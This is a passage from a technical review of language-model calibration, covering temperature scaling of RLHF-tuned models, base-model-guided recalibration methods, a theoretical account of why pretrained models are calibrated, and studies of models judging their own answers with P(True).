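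Temperature scaling cannot add knowledge that a model lacks. Llama 2 7B's confidence hardly separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so a well-chosen temperature would mostly bring that confidence to about 40%, the model's overall accuracy. The repair studies described below report ECE but not AUROC, so they do not show whether the repaired confidence would help a user find the model's mistakes.

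### The constant of 2.5

In 2022, setting the temperature to 2.5 largely restored the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF model on three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues were not surprised that the model needed this adjustment, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Similarly, earlier work on gender bias had found that RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature.

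If tuning had only multiplied every score by 2.5, dividing the scores by 2.5 would recover the base model's probabilities exactly. But tuning also changes which options score highest, and it can sharpen the probabilities more on some tasks than on others.

He and colleagues tried the same constant temperature on Llama-2-Chat 70B and found it a strong baseline across their seven tasks, but they warn that the best temperature can differ greatly between tasks.

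The best temperature also varies between models. Jin and colleagues fitted two temperatures for each of four tuned models, one on multiple-choice questions like those in the test and one on Alpaca, the instruction dataset.

| Tuned model | ECE, unadjusted | $T$ from multiple choice | ECE | $T$ from Alpaca | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
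| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |

A single temperature per model works well when it is fitted on suitable questions, as it did in 2022. The 2022 value of 2.5 would be close for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but much too low for Mistral. The temperatures fitted on Alpaca for Tülu 3 and Vicuna are below 1, so they made overconfident models even more confident. Alpaca is a severe test because it consists of instructions with written responses, but the result shows that a temperature fitted on the wrong data can make calibration worse than using none.

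### Using the base model as a guide

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers, and using only a few can give a poor fit. If a model gets five out of five sample questions right, for example, the best-fitting temperature is near zero, which pushes its confidence to nearly 100%. He et al. found that five labelled questions per task were too few to calibrate Llama-2-Chat 70B reliably with the usual method. On OpenbookQA, the fitted temperature was worse than no adjustment.

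They instead chose the temperature that brought the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model:

$$\min_T \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x_i)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{tuned},T}(y \mid x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The base model's probabilities show how uncertain it is about each question, which is more informative than whether one answer was right. He and colleagues arranged the five examples in every possible order and used only the last question in each prompt. By then the base model had seen the other four examples and was best calibrated. This method was the only one they tested that improved calibration on all seven tasks. They published the results as charts, without ECE figures in the text.

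The method relies on the base model being well calibrated, and it works poorly when the two models choose different answers. If the base model ranks B first and the tuned model ranks A first, no temperature can make the tuned model rank B first. The fit can only flatten the tuned model's probabilities, and too many such questions make that model underconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) identifies this problem in fitting to unlabelled questions. Its method, DACA, leaves out the questions on which the models disagree.

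Discarding the questions on which the base and tuned models disagree can remove a lot of data. Luo and colleagues found median disagreement rates of 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of maths word problems. SupportCal keeps these questions but gives them less weight. Suppose the base model assigns a probability of 0.40 to its own choice and 0.30 to the tuned model's. Its relative support for the tuned model's choice is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the same ratio averages 0.80 in a few other base models, the question gets a weight of 0.75 × 0.80, or 0.60. Questions on which the models agree get a weight of 1.

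| Tuned model and test | ECE, unadjusted | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MedMCQA | 0.231 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B, MathQA | 0.292 | 0.066 | 0.061 |
| Average of 12 models, MedMCQA | 0.319 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Average of 7 models, MathQA | 0.264 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

For Llama 3 8B, nearly all the improvement comes from fitting to the base model rather than from the extra weighting. Averaging the model's answers over rotated option orders did even better on MathQA, with an ECE of 0.018, but left an ECE of 0.129 on MedMCQA. The base-model methods are also less effective on some other tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of tweets, where Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.138 with DACA and 0.115 with SupportCal.

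These methods need no labels, but Luo and colleagues fitted each temperature on 30% of a dataset and tested it on the rest, so the results do not show that a temperature fitted on one task works on others. Model size also has no consistent effect on calibration error after recalibration. From Qwen2.5 7B to 32B, SupportCal's ECE fell from 0.060 to 0.034 on MedMCQA but rose from 0.034 to 0.074 on MathQA.

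### Training the model again

Xiao and colleagues instead changed the weights, using what they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They trained a tuned model to produce the right letter on 3,000 questions from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenbookQA. They tested the model on other questions from those datasets and on ARC-Challenge, which they had not used for training.

| Tuned model and test | ECE, unadjusted | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
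|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, same datasets | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 |
| Tülu 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| OLMo 2 7B, same datasets | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| OLMo 2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |

Accuracy rose slightly in all four cases, and the models kept most of their quality as assistants. A version that also trained on the question text raised Tülu 3's accuracy on the same datasets from 62.3% to 83.4%, but its ECE was 0.090. On ARC-Challenge, the model was no more accurate than with the simpler method.

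The OLMo 2 result on ARC-Challenge is the best evidence that a repair can carry over to a new test, but the two tests are similar. ARC-Challenge, like OpenbookQA, has four lettered options and covers school science. Fine-tuning's large advantage on Tülu 3 may be partly due to a poorly fitted temperature. On a similar mix of questions, Jin and colleagues got an ECE of 0.022 for the same model with temperature scaling alone.

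Jin and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of calibration-aware fine-tuning. In their tests, training on multiple-choice questions raised ECE from 0.178 to 0.241 for Tülu 3 and from 0.112 to 0.237 for OLMo 2. They used a different learning rate and batch size from the original study and added a calibration term to the loss, so the method may be sensitive to these choices.

They designed their own method, CALM, to work on tasks it has not seen. It trains the model on Alpaca with the usual loss while adjusting a scale and a shift for each vocabulary token, to keep predictions as spread out as the training allows. On multiple-choice questions, ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.105 for Tülu 3 and from 0.112 to 0.088 for OLMo 2.

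Tülu 3's ECE varied widely over three training runs, with a mean of 0.110 and a standard deviation of 0.085, and its average accuracy on five standard benchmarks fell from 72.8% to 67.0%. OLMo 2 was stable and lost no accuracy on those benchmarks, but temperature scaling on Alpaca gave it a lower ECE (0.061) with almost no compute.

The models had less calibration error to correct when they answered in their own words. Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, and tested semantic calibration on TriviaQA. CALM barely changed Tülu 3's error (0.051 before and 0.049 after) and left OLMo 2's at 0.072. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, even with its best setting, raised the error to 0.075 for Tülu 3 and 0.160 for OLMo 2.

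## Why are base models calibrated at all, and does the reason predict an effect of size?

Pretraining trains a base model only to give a high probability to the next token of existing text, not to judge how reliable its answers are. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a paper by a team at Apple, argues that calibration appears anyway because a simple adjustment would lower a miscalibrated model's loss, and pretraining should already have found any adjustment that simple. Size plays no direct part in the argument, and in the team's tests, base models that answered directly were well calibrated at almost every size.

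### A miscalibrated model pays for it

The argument is about semantic calibration, where a model's confidence is the share of its sampled answers that agree with the most common one.

Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its favourite answer on many questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual text. The part of the loss that depends on this confidence is

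$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

With 60% confidence, the loss would be $-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673$, which is 0.023 lower per question. The model can achieve this without any new knowledge, just by multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3.

In general, let $c$ be the confidence, and let $a$ be 1 if the favourite answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adjustment $\tau(c)$ sets how far to raise or lower the log-odds of the favourite answer at each level of confidence, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much of the adjustment to apply. As the adjustment begins, the loss $L$ changes at the rate

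$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tau(c)\,(c-a)\bigr].$$

If the model is overconfident at some level, a negative $\tau$ there makes this rate negative, so the loss falls. The rate is zero for every $\tau$ only if accuracy equals confidence at every level, which is the definition of calibration. The loss is convex in $\varepsilon$, so a rate of zero means no adjustment of this kind can help. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss.

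An approximate version also holds. For cross-entropy, the best adjustment reduces the loss by at least twice the square of the calibration error. An error of 0.10 therefore leaves a possible reduction of at least 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example. But moving a prediction from 70% to the correct 69% would reduce the loss by only about 0.0002, so pretraining puts little pressure on the model to remove the last percentage point of error.

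### The model has to foresee its own answer

A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose its confidence in Canberra should fall from 70% to 60%. It should then start with "Canberra" less often and with "Sydney" more often, but it may also start with "The", and the right change there depends on how often those answers go on to name Canberra. The probability of "The" should stay the same if 70% of them do, and fall by about a tenth if 90% do.

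For each candidate token, let $g$ be the probability that the model will end up giving its favourite answer if it writes that token next. The adjusted probability of the token is then proportional to

$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl[1 + (e^{\tau}-1)\,g\bigr].$$

A model that can estimate $g$ needs only a small extra calculation to make the adjustment. It has to predict which answer it will give, but not which answer is right.

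The Apple team prove some of these steps and conjecture the others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment to its confidence would lower its loss. | proved |
| Pretraining has already made every adjustment that the model could easily learn. | assumed, with a proof of a weaker claim |
| If a model can foresee its own answers, the adjustment is easy to learn. | proved only that a small circuit could compute it |

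The weaker claim behind the assumption comes from earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues. Roughly, if a small network can represent an adjustment to a model's predictions, then minimising the loss over slightly larger networks leaves nothing to gain from that adjustment. This result assumes ideal minimisation, whereas real pretraining stops at weights that may not minimise the loss.

The argument also requires the test questions to resemble part of the pretraining text. TruthfulQA may not meet this condition, because human writing repeats the misconceptions it covers, yet the large 2022 models were well calibrated on it. This doesn't refute the argument, because models could still be calibrated when its conditions aren't met.

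### Over 650 evaluations

The argument leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models tuned by preference training or reinforcement learning need not be calibrated, because those methods do not minimise cross-entropy. And chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its reasoning first, may break calibration, because the model often can't predict its answer before it has done that reasoning.

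To test this, the team ran over 650 evaluations on base and tuned models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from four datasets. GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level) cover mathematics, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA cover factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, with chain of thought.

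Each prompt had five worked examples, and each model answered every question 50 times. For factual questions, a separate model, Qwen3 14B, judged which answers meant the same thing. The team compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. They measured calibration with a version of ECE that smooths over nearby confidences instead of sorting them into bins.

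Nearly all the base models, including those with 1B parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Many tuned models were overconfident, and comparing Mistral 7B with its Zephyr versions suggested that preference training was the cause.

Chain of thought made base models much worse calibrated on mathematics, though they were well calibrated when they answered directly. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the Qwen3 base models with 4B, 8B and 14B parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 with direct answers, and between 0.20 and 0.23 with chain of thought.

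With chain of thought, the base models were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its lead over the other answers was often modest. If 60% of a model's attempts reach the right answer and the rest are spread over different wrong answers, its confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right nearly every time. Part of this miscalibration comes from scoring the most common answer rather than each attempt, although direct answers were well calibrated under the same scoring.

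The team also tested the explanation by training a small LoRA adapter on each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, to predict the answers that the model would give from a GSM8K question alone. For chain of thought, the adapter had to predict the final answer without generating the reasoning first. The better the adapter predicted the model's answers, the better calibrated the model was.

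This supports the idea that foresight matters, and the test can predict which models will be calibrated without an answer key. But it has only 15 points (five sizes in three answer styles), and most of the points with poor foresight and poor calibration are chain-of-thought runs. Something else about chain of thought could cause both.

### Size matters only through foresight

The argument does not require a calibrated model to know much. If a small model names Canberra in 20% of its answers, on questions where its favourite answer is right 20% of the time, its confidence needs no adjustment. A larger model that is right 80% of the time at 80% confidence is no better calibrated. Consistent with this, calibration error had no correlation with accuracy among base models that answered directly. The team used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because many developers do not publish their training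 details.

Size could still matter indirectly if a small model can't predict its own answers. In one case in the adapter test, the 0.5B model predicted its answers poorly and was poorly calibrated when it answered in full sentences, which requires predicting further ahead. Under this argument, calibration could therefore improve with size until a model can predict its own answer, but there is no reason for it to improve after that.

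The evidence for a flat trend is limited because a model that knows nothing about a question tends to scatter its answers, which puts both its confidence and its accuracy near zero. Its calibration error is then small even if its confidence doesn't distinguish the few questions it gets right from the rest. The Pythia results on MMLU have the same problem. AUROC figures would show whether confidence makes that distinction, but there are none here either.

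The choice of models limits it too. Qwen2.5 provides a good series of seven general-purpose base models, from 0.5B to 72B, but Llama provides only two, 3.1 8B and 70B. The tests did not include Pythia or OLMo.

### Why the 2022 size trend can still be right

The 2022 size trend comes from multiple-choice questions with lettered options, while the flat trend comes from answers in the model's own words. Both results can be true, because many small models, including Pythia 6.9B, can't match an answer to its letter even when they can give that answer in words. Such a model could be well calibrated on answers in its own words but badly calibrated on letters.

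The 2022 finding that calibration was poorer when models wrote out the whole answer doesn't contradict the new results either. That test used the probability of one exact wording, whereas semantic calibration uses the total probability of all the wordings of an answer.

The size trend still doesn't fit the explanation well, because the theory also covers lettered questions, as a special case. A letter is a single token, so the probability a model gives it is already the model's forecast of what it will answer. Even a model that can't use letters could be calibrated by giving each of them 25%. That adjustment looks very easy, yet the small Pythia models missed it and were overconfident on MMLU.

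A possible reason is that the adjustment must be specific to lettered questions. The team point out that a model can be calibrated on several kinds of question at once only if it can tell them apart. Lettered exams probably make up a small share of pretraining text, so better calibration on them would barely reduce the total loss, and a small model may reduce its loss more by learning other things. If so, the 2022 trend would reflect how well models of different sizes learn a rare format.

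This explanation is a conjecture, but researchers could test it on OLMo 2. They could ask the base models at all four sizes the same questions, once with lettered answer choices and once in open-ended form, and search the published training data for exams with lettered choices. If the explanation is right, calibration should improve with size mainly in the lettered format, and the improvement should be smaller in a model that saw many such exams.

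### Five things called calibration

Other studies of size use further measures, and each compares different quantities.

| Measure | The model's confidence | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Lettered | probability of the chosen letter | how often that letter is right |
| Semantic | share of sampled answers with the most common meaning | how often that answer is right |
| Next-token | probability of the most likely next token | how often that token comes next in human text |
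| Mean token probability | geometric mean over the tokens of an answer or claim | how often the answer or claim is right |
| Entropy | average uncertainty per token while the model writes | its average loss per token on human text |

### Next tokens in ten sizes of Pythia

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured next-token calibration on web pages from an August 2026 crawl, which they chose to reduce overlap with the training data. They tested ten Pythia sizes, from 12B down to 14M, which is smaller than any model in the original suite. Each model made 92,160 predictions, and their ECE with 15 equal-width bins was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points.

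These errors are tiny. Even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.4 points by chance on a sample of this size if its predictions were spread evenly over the bins. The published range doesn't show which sizes did best, but the paper's recalibration results show how much each size would gain from a correction. These results come close to directly testing the assumption that pretraining leaves no easy way to reduce the loss. The gains below are in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

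| Pythia model | Correcting only the top token's probability | Correcting all the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.226 | 1.975 |
| 160M | 0.004 | 1.689 |
| 1B | 0.150 | 0.497 |
| 2.8B | 0.131 | 0.354 |
| 12B | 0.310 | 0.570 |

Of the ten Pythia sizes, the 12B model improves most when the top token's probability is corrected, though its loss falls by only 0.044%. Larger Pythia models are therefore not better calibrated as measured by ECE. However, correcting all the probabilities at once improves larger models less, which suggests that their probabilities for the less likely tokens are better calibrated.

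Qwen2.5 shows a small size effect. ECE fell by 0.69 percentage points from 0.5B to 14B (95% interval 0.32 to 0.91) and hardly changed from 14B to 72B. Most question-answering tests would not detect a reduction this small. Next-token calibration on web pages is also weak evidence of how well calibrated a model's answers are, since many of the tokens are ordinary grammar and phrasing.

### Short and long answers from Llama

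*LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) compared Llama models on eight tests with answers of different lengths. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were right. For paragraph-length answers, GPT-3.5 first split the text into claims and matched each to the words that expressed it, so every claim had its own confidence. The table averages the paper's ECE figures over the tests of each length.

| Answer length | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
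|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase (three tests) | 0.136 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| Sentence (two tests) | 0.114 | 0.118 | 0.126 | 0.107 | 0.098 |
| Paragraph (three tests) | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.168 | 0.162 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better calibrated on short answers but not necessarily on longer ones. The averages for the first LLaMA generation fit this conclusion, but Llama 2 13B was slightly better calibrated than Llama 2 7B at every length.

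The trend for short answers depends heavily on one dataset, TriviaQA, where ECE fell from 0.133 for LLaMA 13B to 0.052 for 30B. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, the 30B model had the worst ECE of its generation, at 0.169. The 30B model was also the only one run in compressed form. On TriviaQA, the more confident half of its answers was 46.2% accurate, compared with 56.4% for the more confident half of the 13B model's answers.

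GPT-2 XL, with only 1.5B parameters, had a lower ECE than every Llama model on four of the five phrase and sentence tests. It rarely assigned high confidence to an answer, and few of its answers were correct. On Natural Questions, even among the more confident half of its answers, only 6.2% were correct.

The loss argument implies nothing about these results, because it concerns the total probability of an answer over all its wordings. Pretraining does not push the geometric mean of token probabilities towards the chance that an answer is right. A model can give an answer a high total probability but spread it over many wordings, and the choice of wording matters more in longer answers.

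### Uncertainty over long texts

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, studied what happens when a model keeps writing. Entropy calibration requires that a model be as uncertain about its own text as its loss on human text warrants:

$$\text{entropy calibration error} = \bigl|\,H - L\,\bigr|$$

Here $H$ is the average of $-\ln p$ per token when the model writes the text itself, and $L$ is the same average on human text. This test doesn't use questions with right answers. If $H$ is too high relative to $L$, the model is underconfident and its writing drifts into incoherence, and if $H$ is too low, the writing becomes repetitive.

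They gave base models from Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia articles, stories or programming solutions, and let them continue to at most 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose above the loss on human text, and the gap widened as the text grew. They then fitted a power law with error proportional to $N^{b}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The last two columns give the error that would remain after a tenfold increase in size.

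| Model families | $b$, prose | $b$, code | Error left, prose | Error left, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Llama 2 | about 0 | about -0.2 | 100% | 63% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | about -0.13 | about -0.35 | 74% | 45% |

For prose, then, larger Pythia and Llama 2 models accumulate errors about as quickly as smaller ones. The newer families improve a little with size, possibly because developers finish pretraining on cleaner and less varied text. That explanation remains a guess because only Pythia's training data are public.

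Cao and colleagues trace the slow improvement to rare words and ideas. In their simplified model, a text goes wrong when the writer produces a token seen only once in training. If the frequency of the token at rank $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the chance of such a token after training on $m$ tokens is proportional to $m^{1/\alpha-1}$. For prose, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the exponent is near 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5, so the exponent is about -0.33, close to the values for the newer models. This match is encouraging but rests on only three datasets.

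A model can be well calibrated on next tokens and still drift in this way. In next-token tests, the model always predicts from human text, so one bad prediction can't affect the next. When the model generates text, each small error becomes part of the input for later predictions.

The drift also fits the idea that pretraining makes only the adjustments that are easy to learn. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could, in principle, correct its entropy without increasing its loss by adjusting the probability of each candidate token according to how uncertain the text after it would be. Their procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. If a base model can't predict how a chain of reasoning will end, it is unlikely to have learned to predict a thousand tokens ahead in prose.

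## Can open models judge whether their own answers are right?

Open models can usually judge their own answers better than chance, and training on about a thousand graded answers makes them considerably better at it. But nobody appears to have repeated the 2022 test closely enough to confirm or refute its result. The tests on open models either gave no worked examples in the prompt, used tuned models, or used an older, weaker family of base models.

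### How the 2022 test worked

Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True) in three steps:

1. The model answers a question. The answer is a random sample from the model's own probabilities (a temperature of 1), so it is not always the most likely one.
2. A new prompt repeats the question, presents the sample as a proposed answer, and asks whether it is (A) True or (B) False.
3. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A).

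Nothing in the prompt shows that the model wrote the answer. The task has the same form as the True/False questions with options written by people, but it is probably harder, because the model already gave its own wrong answers a fair probability.

In a second version, the prompt also lists five sampled answers, including the one to be judged, as "brainstormed ideas". For example, if the proposed answer to "Who was the third president of the United States?" is James Monroe, the list might contain Thomas Jefferson twice and Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each.

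The worked examples were either a fixed set of six written by hand, three with a right answer and three with a wrong one, or a set of 20 from the same task as the question. The six-example prompt was the first the team tried, and they did not optimise it. Kadavath and colleagues call this prompt "zero-shot" because its examples do not come from the task, but the examples still show the model how to judge an answer.

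### Results on five tasks

The models gave short answers on TriviaQA, arithmetic, and Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. On GSM8K they wrote out a full solution, and on HumanEval they wrote a Python function, which counts as right if it passes a set of tests.

With the fixed prompt, the 52B model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, but its values were typically close to 50%. On arithmetic, almost all of them were above 50%. The 20 examples improved calibration much more than they improved AUROC.

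A possible reason is that the 20 examples show the model how often answers to that kind of question are right. The fixed prompt suggests a rate of 50%. If the real rate is 20%, a model that learns this from the examples should multiply its odds by 1/4, which turns a P(True) of 0.60 into 0.27 and one of 0.40 into 0.14. Both values fall but their order stays the same, so calibration improves and AUROC does not change.

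Listing five samples helped a lot on the three short-answer tasks and less on GSM8K and HumanEval. Combining 20 examples with five samples gave the best Brier score on every task. But on GSM8K and HumanEval, the fixed prompt was better at picking out a mostly correct set of answers, possibly because the solutions are long. Kadavath and colleagues published nearly all of these results only as charts.

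### Why small models can look like good judges

Most measures of P(True) improved with size, but the Brier score did not clearly improve on arithmetic, GSM8K or HumanEval, because the smaller models got almost everything wrong there. For example, a hypothetical small model that is right 2% of the time and always gives a P(True) of 0.02 would have a Brier score of about 0.02, where lower is better. A large model that is right half the time would have a worse score, 0.16, if it gave a P(True) of 0.80 to half of its answers, of which 80% were right, and 0.20 to the other half, of which 20% were right.

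| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Large | 50% | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.80 |

The small model's Brier score is an eighth of the large model's, even though its P(True) is the same for every answer. Comparing each score with a constant forecast's corrects for this. The large model's score is 36% better than the constant forecast's, and the small model's is no better.

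The evidence that judging improves faster than answering is that answers with a P(True) above 50% are right more often than answers overall, by a margin that grows with model size. Accuracy also affects this margin. Suppose a judge never improves and always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of accepted answers | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 points |
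| 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 70% | 90% | 20 points |

The margin nearly triples as accuracy rises from 5% to 30%, even though the judge is no better. A widening margin is therefore weak evidence of better judging on tasks where the smallest models' accuracy is near zero. AUROC does not have this problem, and Kadavath and colleagues found that it rose with model size when models judged their own samples. Larger models in the 2022 series were therefore better judges, but the margin does not show that they improved faster at judging than at answering.

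### Four sets of tests on open models

Researchers who test P(True) on open models mostly use it as a baseline for their own methods, so they often publish few details about it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) kept worked examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) and *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) used none.

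| Study | Models | Type | Worked examples | Samples listed | As size or capability grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic, 800M to 52B | base | six or 20 | none or five | most measures improve |
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT, 2.7B to 30B | base | 10 | yes | published only as a chart |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral, 7B to 70B | tuned | up to 20 | yes | AUROC seems to improve |
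| Kapoor and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | both | none | none | AUROC improves slightly, ECE does not |
| Kapikiran and colleagues | five models from different families | tuned | none | none | no improvement |

Another difference from the 2022 test is that all four open-model teams scored the model's most likely answer, or something close to it, whereas Kadavath and colleagues scored random samples. Suppose a model names Jefferson in 80% of its answers and Monroe in 20%. In the 2022 test, the model sometimes has to judge Monroe, which the other samples make easy to reject. If it only has to judge Jefferson, it gets none of these easy rejections, so its AUROC will probably be lower even if it is just as good a judge.

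None of the four teams tested Pythia or OLMo, or gave base Llama models worked examples of judging answers, which would be the obvious way to repeat the 2022 test on models stronger than OPT.

### P(True) against semantic entropy

The test by Kuhn and colleagues is the closest to the original, because it used base models of four sizes, ten worked examples and a list of the model's own sampled answers. The questions came from TriviaQA and from CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given.

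They compared P(True) with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. If $p(c)$ is the total probability of all the sampled answers with meaning $c$, then

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\ln p(c).$$

Suppose a model asked "What is the capital of France?" answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 0.94. Combining the two Paris answers first gives 0.33, which better reflects the low uncertainty about the answer.

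For the 30B OPT model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. P(True) did so much worse that Kuhn and colleagues left it out of their opening chart to avoid stretching the scale. This is the strongest evidence against the 2022 result on open models, but OPT is a weak family. The 30B model answered only half of the TriviaQA questions correctly, even when partial overlap with the reference answer counted as correct. Its prompt also had half as many worked examples as the one used in 2022. P(True) could therefore have failed because OPT has limited ability to learn from a prompt.

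Farquhar and colleagues got better results from tuned models. They tested Llama 2 Chat at 7B, 13B and 70B, Falcon Instruct at 7B and 40B, and Mistral 7B Instruct. The models answered in full sentences on five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and math word problems. AUROC averaged 0.698 for P(True) and 0.790 for semantic entropy across the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

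They also report that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, while semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. The P(True) result agrees with the direction of the 2022 trend, and three of the models come from one Llama generation. The support is still indirect because the models were tuned and the paper's main text doesn't give P(True) figures by model size.

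The gap between the two measures is surprising because the P(True) prompt already lists the sampled answers. A model could roughly approximate semantic entropy by counting how many of them agree. For OPT 30B on TriviaQA, the number of different meanings among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.79 on its own. The 2022 models judged short answers better when the prompt included the samples, so they made some use of this information. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models contain more information about their own mistakes than P(True) reveals.

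### Prompts without worked examples

Kapikiran and colleagues asked tuned models to judge a single answer without demonstrations. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and MedMCQA in their own words, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, graded the answers. The table includes OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, MMLU | AUROC, TruthfulQA | AUROC, MMLU | AUROC, MedMCQA |
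|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.9% | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.652 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.5% | 0.712 | 0.668 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48.1% | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.675 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 60.0% | 0.509 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.8% | 0.708 | 0.622 | 0.639 |

The three small models judged their own answers about as well as GPT-4.1 did, except for Ministral on TruthfulQA. GPT-OSS did no better than chance. The cause seems to be the True/False question rather than a lack of information, because the probability of its answer text separated right answers from wrong ones on MedMCQA with an AUROC of 0.743. GPT-OSS normally reasons before it answers, so a probability measured without that reasoning may not be informative.

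These results do not rule out an effect of size, because every model comes from a different family with its own tuning. The prompt also had the models judge whether the answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so a model could reasonably reject a correct answer for being uninformative.

Small changes in scoring can affect the results a great deal. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) had models judge statements from a dataset, not their own answers. On English statements, AUROC was 0.62 using the raw probability of "True" and 0.74 after renormalising over "True" and "False". Kapoor's and Kapikiran's teams both renormalised, so raw probabilities cannot explain their weak results.

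Asking a model to state its confidence as a number can also work much better than P(True). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) when three models answered questions about tables. For one of them, Google's closed Gemini, the AUROC was 0.507 with P(True) and 0.812 with stated confidence.

### Training on graded answers

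Kapoor and colleagues argue that models need training, not just prompting, to judge their answers. They compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, along with the tuned version of each. Their main test was MMLU, both in its usual multiple-choice form and without the options, so the models had to answer in their own words.

For the prompting approach, they showed a model the question and its answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and took the renormalised probability of "yes". For training, they collected about 20,000 of the model's answers to questions from 16 other datasets, graded each as right or wrong, and tried three methods:

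- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's last layer and leaves the model unchanged.
- LoRA, with the same kind of classifier on top of the adapted model.
- LoRA with a prompt, which trains the model itself to answer "yes" or "no" correctly.

LoRA with a prompt worked best overall, with an average ECE of 0.108 and AUROC of 0.716 across the six models. Both figures come from training with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones. Without the penalty, AUROC was almost the same (0.702) but ECE rose to 0.299, so the models still ranked their answers well while their confidence became unreliable.

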